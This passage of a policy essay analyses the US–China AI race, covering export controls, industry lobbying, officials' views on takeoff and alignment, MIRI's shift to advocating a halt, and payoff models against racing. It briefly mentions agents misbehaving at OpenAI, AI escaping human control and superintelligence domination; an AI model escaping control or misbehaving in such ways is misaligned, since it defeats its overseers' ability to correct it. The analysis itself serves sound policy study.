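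The evidence on that question somewhat favours Anthropic. The company points out that China launched its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the controls began, so the controls can't have caused them, though they may have added urgency. Anthropic also reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies name the chip shortage as a main constraint. The executives have little reason to invent this, because it gives Washington a reason to keep the controls, though it might give them an excuse for being behind.

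### China as an argument against regulation

Technology companies warned about China to avoid regulation well before they worried publicly about losing control of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice to the years after the Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. At a 2018 Senate hearing about a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted technologies such as facial recognition.

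Other companies used the same warning to sell their products. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large military contracts during those years. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

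This history is good evidence that the argument is useful to people with no particular beliefs about AI risk, but weaker evidence about any one person. Aschenbrenner may have bet on his own forecast because he believed it. Transformer itself acknowledges that some advocates are true believers. It also reports that Biden administration officials tightened export controls partly because they thought AGI might come soon and suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Those beliefs about takeoff speed contributed to a policy that cost American chipmakers money.

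The article draws on a paper, not yet published at the time, that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the author's post at the Tarbell Center. The foundation funded some of the think tanks that the article says shaped the export controls, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The author was criticizing people funded by the same foundation, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible. But the article's sympathy for regulation fits the foundation's concern with catastrophic risk.

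Leach studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and grouped the testimony by theme. She found that industry witnesses often linked light regulation with American values. The head of one small AI company, for example, warned senators against adopting rules like China's. Leach doesn't count how often each theme appeared, so her examples show that companies made the argument but not how much they relied on it.

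Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the argument that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks a lead gained by deregulating won't last, because AI capabilities spread within months. He also argues that good rules often help innovation, since companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. Weaker oversight, in his view, makes a country less secure, because it lets dangerous capabilities spread and encourages everyone to build systems they can't control.

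His first point is the most damaging to OpenAI's 2025 requests. If rivals catch up within months anyway, dropping a safety rule gains a brief advantage and leaves the danger in place. The figures he relies on need some care, because scores on the same tests tend to converge as the best models approach full marks, even when real differences remain. Anthropic would add that the gap closed partly because China had smuggled chips and copied American models. That supports better controls but not weaker safety rules at home, which Anthropic didn't ask for.

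Abiri believes the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. But he argues that it would be a mistake for a country even if everyone involved were sincere.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

David Sacks and others have made the opposite accusation, that companies want regulation because it will shut out their competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how sincere and selfish people end up supporting the same rule. His example was laws in parts of the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they removed legal competition for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians for doing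 so. Neither group had to deceive or even speak to the other.

In the dispute over AI rules, the "Baptists" are people who fear a catastrophe and the "bootleggers" are companies that would gain from the rules. The same company can have both motives. For example, a safety researcher at Anthropic may want compulsory testing because she is frightened of what AI could do, while a colleague in sales may like it because a cheaper rival would struggle to comply.

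In Yandle's example, the Sunday laws stopped people from selling liquor but not from drinking it, and a ban on drinking would have ruined the bootleggers' trade. The details of a rule can therefore reveal more about the bootleggers' influence than the list of its supporters does. If compulsory audits cost $20 million a year, they would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A rule that required both companies to have the audits would protect Anthropic from competition, whether or not anybody intended that.

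Both companies have proposed exempting small developers. Amodei's tests would apply only above a threshold of computing power, and OpenAI's proposed national rules would cover only the few companies that build the most powerful models and would not restrict open models. These limits address much of the accusation, but not all of it. A newcomer would cross the threshold just as it was becoming a serious rival to the leaders. And a developer can't recall a model that anyone can download, so a government with the power to block dangerous releases would probably treat open models more strictly.

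Even a rule that favours large companies may be worth having. Certifying a new airliner is so expensive that few companies can attempt it, which benefits Boeing and Airbus but also makes passengers safer. If a cheaper rule would prevent the same harm, the extra cost protects only the incumbents. Otherwise, the incumbents' profit is a side effect of a necessary safety rule, and governments can deal with it separately, for instance by paying for small developers' audits.

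A bill in Congress may help show which developers want national rules mainly for safety and which mainly want to escape state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill originally barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. When OpenAI called for national rules in September, it named no federal bill, although this one already existed. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. The change gives the first group little reason to abandon the bill but removes the second group's best reason to support it.

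## How governments used the argument

Since at least 2021, American officials have argued that the United States should lead in AI, mostly because they want it to be stronger than China. This power argument is that whichever country leads in AI will gain a military and economic advantage. The safety argument is the further claim that AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe if the United States builds it first. A government that openly says it wants to lead to gain power isn't using safety to hide that motive.

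### What American officials said about the risks

| Position | Main reason to lead | Belief about takeoff | Belief about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | Military and economic competition with China | No estimate | People won't use AI that behaves unpredictably |
| Biden administration, 2021 to January 2025 | Keeping China from getting ahead | Transformative AI likely this decade, in one adviser's view | Serious dangers, but manageable |
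| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, November 2024 | Getting AGI first | No estimate | None given |
| Trump's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Winning the Race" | No estimate | Models are hard to predict, which limits their military use |
| Trump, September 2026 | "Whoever wins AI wins" | No estimate, but a decisive prize | A smart president can keep AI in check |

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in a 2018 defense bill, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. The Washington Times (2021) quotes its conclusion that "we must win the AI competition". The commission wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, according to Transformer, and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It worried about unpredictable AI, but largely because commanders and officials would refuse to use it. Four years later, the AI Action Plan called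 for research on interpretability and control, saying that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense. Both treated unreliability mainly as an obstacle to using AI, and hardly as a reason to build it more slowly.

In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). It wanted long-term government contracts for AI companies and priority for AI in defense purchasing. The commission didn't present the program as a way to keep the work under close control, though someone who thought AGI was near and dangerous might want one for that reason.

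The Biden administration came closest to making a safety argument. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (*Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, 2026) that he took office on the premise that China was determined to surpass the United States. In October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that these controls "don't need AGI assumptions" to make sense. Officials justified them by citing other uses of the chips, such as nuclear weapons work and codebreaking.

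His account and Transformer's claim that the controls came partly from a fear of sudden AGI can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Buchanan recalls arriving in 2021 with ideas about AI and computing power that he "couldn't prove to anyone", so the nuclear weapons rationale may have been easier to defend in a meeting. In that case, beliefs about AI influenced the policy more than the official reasons suggested. But Transformer also reports that AGI became a common worry among senior officials only after ChatGPT came out, a month after the first controls. Fear of sudden AGI therefore explains the later tightening better than the original decision.

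Three days before leaving office, Sullivan called two Axios reporters to warn that AI could go catastrophically wrong. The dangers he listed were much wider access to lethal weapons, lost jobs and misinformation, which mostly concern how people use AI and how it affects the economy. He denied being "an AI doomer" and wanted Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on global rules.

The same reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, and summed up the officials' attitude as "Nothing else matters". That is the reporters' paraphrase of people they don't name, so it is weak evidence. But if it is roughly right, these officials talked about safety in public more than they thought about it when planning policy towards China. They seem to have sincerely feared China and to have treated safety as a secondary reason for wanting the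 lead.

Biden's advisers also differed about takeoff. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade. After leaving office, Sullivan published an essay with eight scenarios. In one, as his interviewer on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* described it, a country that falls behind in AI can catch up without much difficulty. In that scenario, a lead would be worth much less than in a race only one country can win.

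*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to identify beliefs that officials leave unstated. Under what it calls the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence can overpower everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, nobody can control a superintelligence, so building it first doesn't help. People who hold these two doctrines expect similarly rapid progress and disagree mainly about control. Under the third, the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance of power.

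A government that would do almost anything to win is therefore assuming that its engineers will be able to control what they build. Evidence that they can't should weaken its case for racing. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, runs a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, but the point about control doesn't depend on his conclusions.

### Whether policy followed the evidence

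Buchanan became convinced of AI's importance between 2018 and 2020, when researchers found that models improved predictably as developers used more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3 strengthened his view in 2020. The chip controls followed in 2022, before most politicians had heard of large language models, and they cost Nvidia sales. In this case, policy did follow evidence about how powerful AI would become, but not evidence about whether anyone could control it.

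After ChatGPT came out, Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. Trump, who had other priorities, revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, though nothing had happened to make AI look safer.

Buchanan told the journalist Ezra Klein, as quoted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, that Biden's team was laying a foundation for something that would arrive after the team left office, and that the next team would have to deal with it. Such a handover is a weakness in any government's plan to use a lead for safety, because the officials who build the lead usually don't get to decide how to use it, and their successors may not share the beliefs that made it seem worth having.

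The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 directly tested the Trump administration's assumption about controlling AI. Kumari reports that when Trump rejected calls for a slowdown that September, he argued that the United States had to keep ahead of China. The New York Times, in an article that Rendall and colleagues cite, reported his view that reining in AI required only a smart president.

Trump could reply that the attack did little damage and that an American slowdown wouldn't stop Chinese agents from doing the same thing. That is a reasonable defense of continuing to build AI, but it doesn't explain why evidence of poor control in America shouldn't change how fast he wants to build it. The administration did agree with China later that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents, a modest response to this kind of danger.

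### Chip sales and staff cuts

A government that believed the race would decide the balance of power, or the safety of AI, would be reluctant to sell its rival chips, the most important input. In July 2025, the same month it released its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how this angered national security experts in Washington. By December the administration had also allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with conditions.

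David Sacks, while he was advising Trump on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, which quotes him, puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. A rough calculation shows what selling chips could cost in months. If the computing power behind leading models grows by a factor of *g* every year, an advantage of *R* times is equal to this many months of growth:

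12 × log *R* ÷ log *g*

Suppose *g* is 4, an invented but plausible figure. A 16-fold advantage in computing power then equals 24 months of growth. If chip sales doubled China's computing power, the advantage would drop to eightfold, or 18 months. The actual lead in models is much shorter than either figure because Chinese developers learn from American ones, and the approved sales may add far less than a doubling. But someone who thinks every month of the lead matters should want to know how much the sales would shorten it before approving them.

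Supporters of the sales can argue that Chinese companies that depend on Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei. Sullivan told Axios that the investor Marc Andreessen had made a related argument to him, that it is better for the world's AI applications to run on "American rails". Sullivan thought this was a fair point. But the argument is about market share, and it does little to address fears about what China would do with the most powerful AI.

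Rendall and his colleagues infer from the chip sales that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. Biden's record also partly supports them. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk told Buchanan that China's imports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the 2022 controls. Buchanan had wanted stricter controls sooner, but he accepted that Sullivan had to balance other concerns, so "nothing else matters" can't have been literally true.

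The cuts to safety staff in early 2025 are weak evidence that Trump's officials wanted less safety work, because the cuts were indiscriminate. The Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, targeted every federal employee still on probation. According to Rendall and his colleagues, this meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety. One likely reason is that so many of them were new, since Buchanan says the Biden administration hired probably more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024. The cuts are better evidence that nobody powerful valued safety work enough to exempt it.

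The government kept some ability to test AI. The AI Safety Institute's director left in February 2025, but the institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and later tested DeepSeek's models.

The administration was also often careless with the American lead in AI, so it wasn't sacrificing safety to a single-minded pursuit of that lead. Buchanan complains that it fired the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, whom he considered one of the best civil servants he had worked with. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, warns that it could squander the lead by driving Chinese AI researchers out of the country.

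### How large a lead would be enough

Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (June 2026) played recordings of two members of Trump's cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that America wanted to keep its lead. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States could not lose the AI arms race. Sacks had drawn a similar conclusion from a lead he considered small. No lead would be a reason to slow down if a large one is a reason to protect it and a small one is a reason to hurry.

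Sullivan's public position had the same problem. In a September 2022 speech he called for "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies, a goal no country can ever finish reaching. Buchanan did give the lead a purpose, which was to give the military and intelligence agencies time to adopt AI. He said the lead "buys us time" and that a country that wastes that time gets "zero points". He compared the situation to the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used better in the Second. That plan didn't include the kind of safety work Dario Amodei had in mind, with months set aside to study the systems themselves.

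Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, tries to explain why nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She argues that the problem is more psychological than technical. Measurements of the best models have consistently put China months behind, but people add other Chinese strengths to the comparison until the American lead no longer feels safe. She examines several of these strengths and finds that they matter little over the period a slowdown would last:

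- **Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Leading Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
- **Data.** Only about 1.1% of the web is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train on much the same text. Progress also depends increasingly on specialized data for later stages of training, an industry that is less developed in China.

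Her argument is strongest for a slowdown of a few months. Over five years, China's cheap electricity and large supply of engineers could matter a great deal, especially if it learns to make its own advanced chips. Tarun Chhabra, another Biden official, concedes in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that America's chipmaking advantage depends on controlling the technology until China can produce it at home. But if the advantage is temporary, that is a reason to use some of it early, because a government that waits for a more comfortable lead may miss the best moment.

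Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, shows another way the threshold for slowing down could keep moving. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, he defines a lead as a set of tasks that a user can do with one country's models but not with the other's. By that definition China leads too, since anyone can run its best open models on their own computers without the developer's permission. American officials would therefore never slow down if they waited until they were ahead in everything.

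A government could set a threshold for pausing by adding the lead it wants to keep to the possible error in its estimate of that lead. Suppose officials want to remain at least three months ahead after a pause, and think their estimate could be two months too high. The threshold would be five months, so with an estimated lead of six and a half months they could pause completely for six weeks, even if China didn't slow down. Both allowances are hypothetical, and a more nervous government would choose larger ones. But once it had published them, outsiders could check whether it paused when its lead passed the threshold.

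This estimate may be too pessimistic. ChinaTalk's analysis of an American slowdown concludes that longer delays before release would probably leave the real gap about the same, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. Limiting American companies' computing power would reduce the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. The United States has therefore probably had enough of a lead for a short slowdown, but one far shorter than the one or two years that Amodei would find most useful.

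### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on AI risk, disputes the premise that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting world dominance. He argues that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and his colleagues, who quote him, largely agree. They think some of the people promoting the story believe it and others may be exaggerating on purpose, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They also see none of the secrecy in AI that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and find that China doesn't talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

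Chinese executives often sound doubtful about winning. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI feared that the gap might be growing, but Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought China could catch up in three to five years. These forecasts are about what Chinese companies can do, however, and a company can compete as hard as possible even if it expects to lose.

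There is also evidence that China is racing. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's main objective. NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in which ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, compared with at least 10 to 12 new models and variants from the main American labs. Mint reports that Qian believes many in the West underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different words for it. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world soon after its July release, though it had fallen to ninth by September.

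Most of this evidence concerns companies. The release of sixteen new models in a month shows intense commercial competition, but it is weak evidence of whether the Chinese government wants superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh can be right about the government even if Alibaba is trying hard to build AGI.

His argument weakens the American case for leading mainly for people who fear that Beijing plans to use superintelligence to dominate other countries, because leading is much less urgent if there is no such plan. It matters little to people who fear an accident, since a dangerous system could cause one whatever a Chinese company's reasons for building it. Amodei's limit on slowing down also applies whatever Beijing intends, as long as Chinese developers keep going when American ones slow.

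In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the belief that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". The evidence that Chinese developers depend on American models partly supports him, since they would find it harder to keep up their present speed if America slowed down. But they would be slowing down because they had nothing to copy, rather than by choice, and the Chinese government could still put more money and chips into catching up if it wanted to.

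#### China's interest in calling safety containment

The Chinese government has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and treats calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. This is convenient for a country that is behind, because it gives Chinese developers a patriotic reason to ignore the warnings. But the suspicion isn't unreasonable, because Sullivan and Amodei have both proposed policies that would keep China behind. Sullivan openly asked for the largest possible lead, and Amodei wants to combine an American slowdown with tighter restrictions on China.

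Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave a less familiar reason for speeding up. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that worry Americans, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to move faster so that they could "also feel the risks". Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023, when it said that safety researchers needed access to the most capable models. Xu's argument is just as convenient for his company, which sells AI chips to Chinese developers.

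China's own policy makes the accusation of fearmongering harder to sustain. In September 2026 the government released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether AI could escape human control. Xi has also said, most recently to Trump, that people must keep AI under their control. The government would have no need to include recursive self-improvement in a national policy document if it considered the idea a foreign scare story. But China also published the framework in English, clearly with Western readers in mind, and such statements are easy to make. A Chinese developer delaying a model that was ready to sell would be better evidence, as it would be for the American companies.

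The United States and China have reached only narrow agreements. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI, and argues that neither country can safely race ahead without talking to the other. In 2026 Trump and Xi added a channel for reporting incidents. A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint points out that China declined an American call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute, and that such a channel can only help after something has gone wrong.

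People who want more than this disagree about whether an American lead helps. Smith thinks China is much likelier to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. In the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that American efforts to hold China back undermine any global framework for safety and risk a conflict. The two agreements do not settle the matter, because the first came when most people thought America was far ahead and the second when the gap looked narrow, and neither required either country to give anything up. The Trump administration has also not fully tried Smith's approach, because it has sought the lead without offering to slow down in return for cooperation.

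### The physicist who left the Manhattan Project

The commission that asked for a new Manhattan Project took as its model a project that continued after Germany had given up its own bomb effort. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the original project in early 1944 because he was afraid that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, a 1985 essay, he recalls believing that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort, and he left. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

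Rotblat asked his colleagues why they were staying. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some worried about their careers. Months earlier, Rotblat had been shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

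Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project out of sincere fear of a German bomb, but by 1944 the project no longer depended on that fear. An American AI programme could go the same way. Officials might support it because they sincerely fear China, while companies, investors and the armed forces acquire their own reasons to continue. The officials' sincerity would then be a poor guide to what would happen if the threat from China faded.

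The comparison fails in one important respect, because Germany had no serious bomb programme by the time Rotblat left, while Chinese companies are building advanced AI and releasing it for anyone to download. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about Beijing's aims, that is a much smaller discovery than Rotblat's. The war with Japan was also a real reason to continue the Manhattan Project, whether or not it was a good one.

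People who leave can also explain their reasons more openly now. Rotblat had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving the Manhattan Project, and he didn't publish a full account for forty years. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he gave his reasons in public, and the company's head of alignment science agreed with part of what he said.

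## What people with less at stake concluded

If AI companies want to lead because of what they stand to gain, people who fear AI about as much but have less to gain should be less supportive of seeking a lead.

People with less at stake are hard to find. Independent researchers need funding, and much of the money for research on AI risk comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. They also have reputations to protect, since someone who has predicted catastrophe for twenty years would be embarrassed to become an optimist. Many have friends at the labs, and some later take jobs there, as Joe Carlsmith did.

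People's beliefs can also determine their stake. Suppose 100 employees support their company leading in AI, then ten change their minds because of new evidence and resign. Only those who kept their stake now support the lead, even though money influenced nobody's reasoning. A group that changed its mind against its own interests is more informative.

### A group that gave up its own plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to create a friendly, self-improving AI. For years, people who followed the institute expected it or a similar group to build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one.

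By 2017 MIRI's plans were more modest. According to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive soon, partly because AI research had become visibly more exciting and better funded. That December, in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI announced new lines of research because its view of the strategic situation had changed.

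MIRI also described how things might go well: some developer would build a "minimal aligned AGI", a system just powerful enough to end the period in which anyone else could cause a catastrophe. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explained that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI itself and wanted to help the developers who were to choose designs they could align. The plan still needed a careful developer to build such a system first, so it was a version of the argument for staying ahead.

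In 2020 MIRI acknowledged that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Between 2018 and 2020, many other safety researchers had come to expect a slow takeoff, but Yudkowsky had not. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect that the first superintelligence would kill everyone. The next year he called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries.

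MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it changed its strategy in 2023 because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

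A person who follows the evidence should stop wanting anyone to lead in AI for the sake of safety once alignment looks close to impossible, and MIRI did. The change was difficult because the institute had to admit that years of its work had not succeeded and make technical research a lower priority. A shortage of money does not explain the change. At the end of 2024, MIRI had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had when it asked for donations, and it cancelled a planned fundraiser (MIRI, 2024).

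MIRI still had a stake in its new conclusion. Its failed research programme looks better if nobody could have solved alignment in time than if MIRI chose the wrong approach. A halt also gives MIRI an important role as the group that warned everyone first. Researchers elsewhere saw the same progress in AI and stayed more hopeful, so the evidence did not lead everyone to MIRI's conclusion. But MIRI's record shows that people who had argued for building advanced AI first could abandon the idea when their beliefs about alignment changed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made a change that large.

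### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assume most of what supporters of a race believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who that is, and that rivals are racing or soon will be. They argue that racing would still be against a country's own interests.

One reason is that alignment would remove only one of the dangers they consider. Even if every system did what its developers intended, someone could misuse one, or a country losing the race could start a war to prevent defeat. Rapid change could also cause a series of breakdowns in society, or competition could lead people to hand more and more decisions to machines. Governments would need laws and agreements to deal with these dangers, and both take time.

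If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw here on a model of AI safety by Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, so people at the labs accept some of the same reasoning.

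They express their conclusions as payoffs. At first, a country that races alone gets 4, and if both countries race, each gets 2. They then lower the payoff for both racing to 1 because of the added danger. They also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a country might need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and theft or sabotage could prevent it from getting one.

| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival holds back | Your payoff if the rival races |
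|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. That is true only in the narrow sense that, in this table, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back. Racing is still better if the rival races, so a country would gain by holding back only if its restraint made the rival less likely to race.

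The payoffs determine how much less likely the rival must be to race for holding back to be the better choice. If the rival races with probability *a* when you race and *b* when you hold back, racing is worth 3 − 2*a* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*b*. Holding back is therefore better when *b* is less than two-thirds of *a*. If China were 90% likely to race against a racing America, holding back would be better for America only if it cut that probability to below 60%.

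Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that their numbers, including the 60%, are meant only to rank the outcomes. But their case does depend on being able to influence the rival. They think that no country is certain to race, that restraint would make a rival less afraid of losing, and that deterrence and verified agreements could do more. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race regardless.

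The result also depends on how hard alignment is. The paper mentions that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a race between the two countries could score −1 instead of 1, and holding back would never be worse than racing. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard therefore needs much less confidence that China will hold back to accept the paper's conclusion.

Their criticism also applies to only some arguments for staying ahead. They define a country as racing when it makes decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI first, and so avoids limits on itself and tries to slow its rivals. That definition fits OpenAI's 2025 requests to the government fairly well, but not someone who wants a lead in order to slow down. Dario Amodei wanted a lead for that reason by September 2026, although he also wanted to hold China back.

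Neither philosopher has an AI product to sell. Their main stake is their reputations. They have since developed similar arguments with Rendall, so reversing their view would be awkward.

### Whether America can afford to slow down

Parrack, who works at the research organization Forethought, assumes that slowing down would make AI safer, as Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had said, and asks whether the United States could do it without giving up too much. His essay therefore tests the claim that it couldn't, but doesn't independently support the three men's fears about AI.

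He infers research speed from computing power. By his estimate, a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' AI is equally capable. On those figures, the American lab could move about 70% of its computing power from research to safety work, security or serving customers and still keep up with the Chinese lab.

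He also considers how much AI each country could use. Suppose America has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. America would have 8.5 units left to run AI for businesses and the armed forces, 17 times China's half unit. Even if China's models caught up in quality, America could run far more AI.

Parrack suggests that pacing might not slow progress overall, because accidents also cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehaviour by its agents. Slower development would also give American labs time to protect their models from theft.

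The weakest assumption is that the advantage in computing power will last and that American labs can use it. Parrack himself says China might pool its chips while American companies could not. If China combined three equal labs, the American lab's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. By the same conversion, the American lab's research would be only about 8% faster. The advantage also depends on export controls, which the Trump administration has already loosened.

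ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely comes from two other groups. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the top American labs have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past experience should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, based on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

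The weakest step is converting computing power into months. If 16 times as much computing power corresponds to 13 months, each month corresponds to roughly 24% more. The table applies this rate to IFP's ratio and Parrack's two ratios, with China assumed to be 6.5 months behind.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead if China couldn't follow | Months China gains by following |
|---|---|---|
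| 16 times (IFP, top labs on each side) | 13 months | 6.5 |
| 9 times (Parrack, whole countries) | 10 months | 4 |
| 3.5 times (Parrack, one lab against another) | 6 months | None |

This check is rough because IFP calculated its rate for its own ratio. But it shows that China's dependence on American work could be large or negligible, depending on whose computing power one counts. The 3.5 figure may be the most relevant for training a single model, since American companies don't share their chips.

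ChinaTalk's estimate leaves out some things that would increase the American lead. Epoch counts from a model's public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. The writer would add about two months to the lead for this. Besides distillation, Chinese labs can follow by waiting for training data to become cheaper, stealing secrets or learning from published research.

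Outsiders can test this estimate. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. If distillation is worth six months to China and the safeguards work, the gap should now start to widen. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and Chinese labs can still learn from the code an American model writes and the tools it uses, even when they can't see its reasoning.

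Parrack and ChinaTalk both disagree with the companies' earlier claim that slowing down would hand the lead to China, but they still treat keeping the lead as a goal.

### Independent support for a lead

As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that countries deter one another from building superintelligence. They would use sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centers, and each country would hold back because it expected its rivals to wreck any project that got too far ahead. The paper therefore doesn't support an American race, though it does recommend that America be strong in AI, with more chipmaking at home and more AI in its armed forces.

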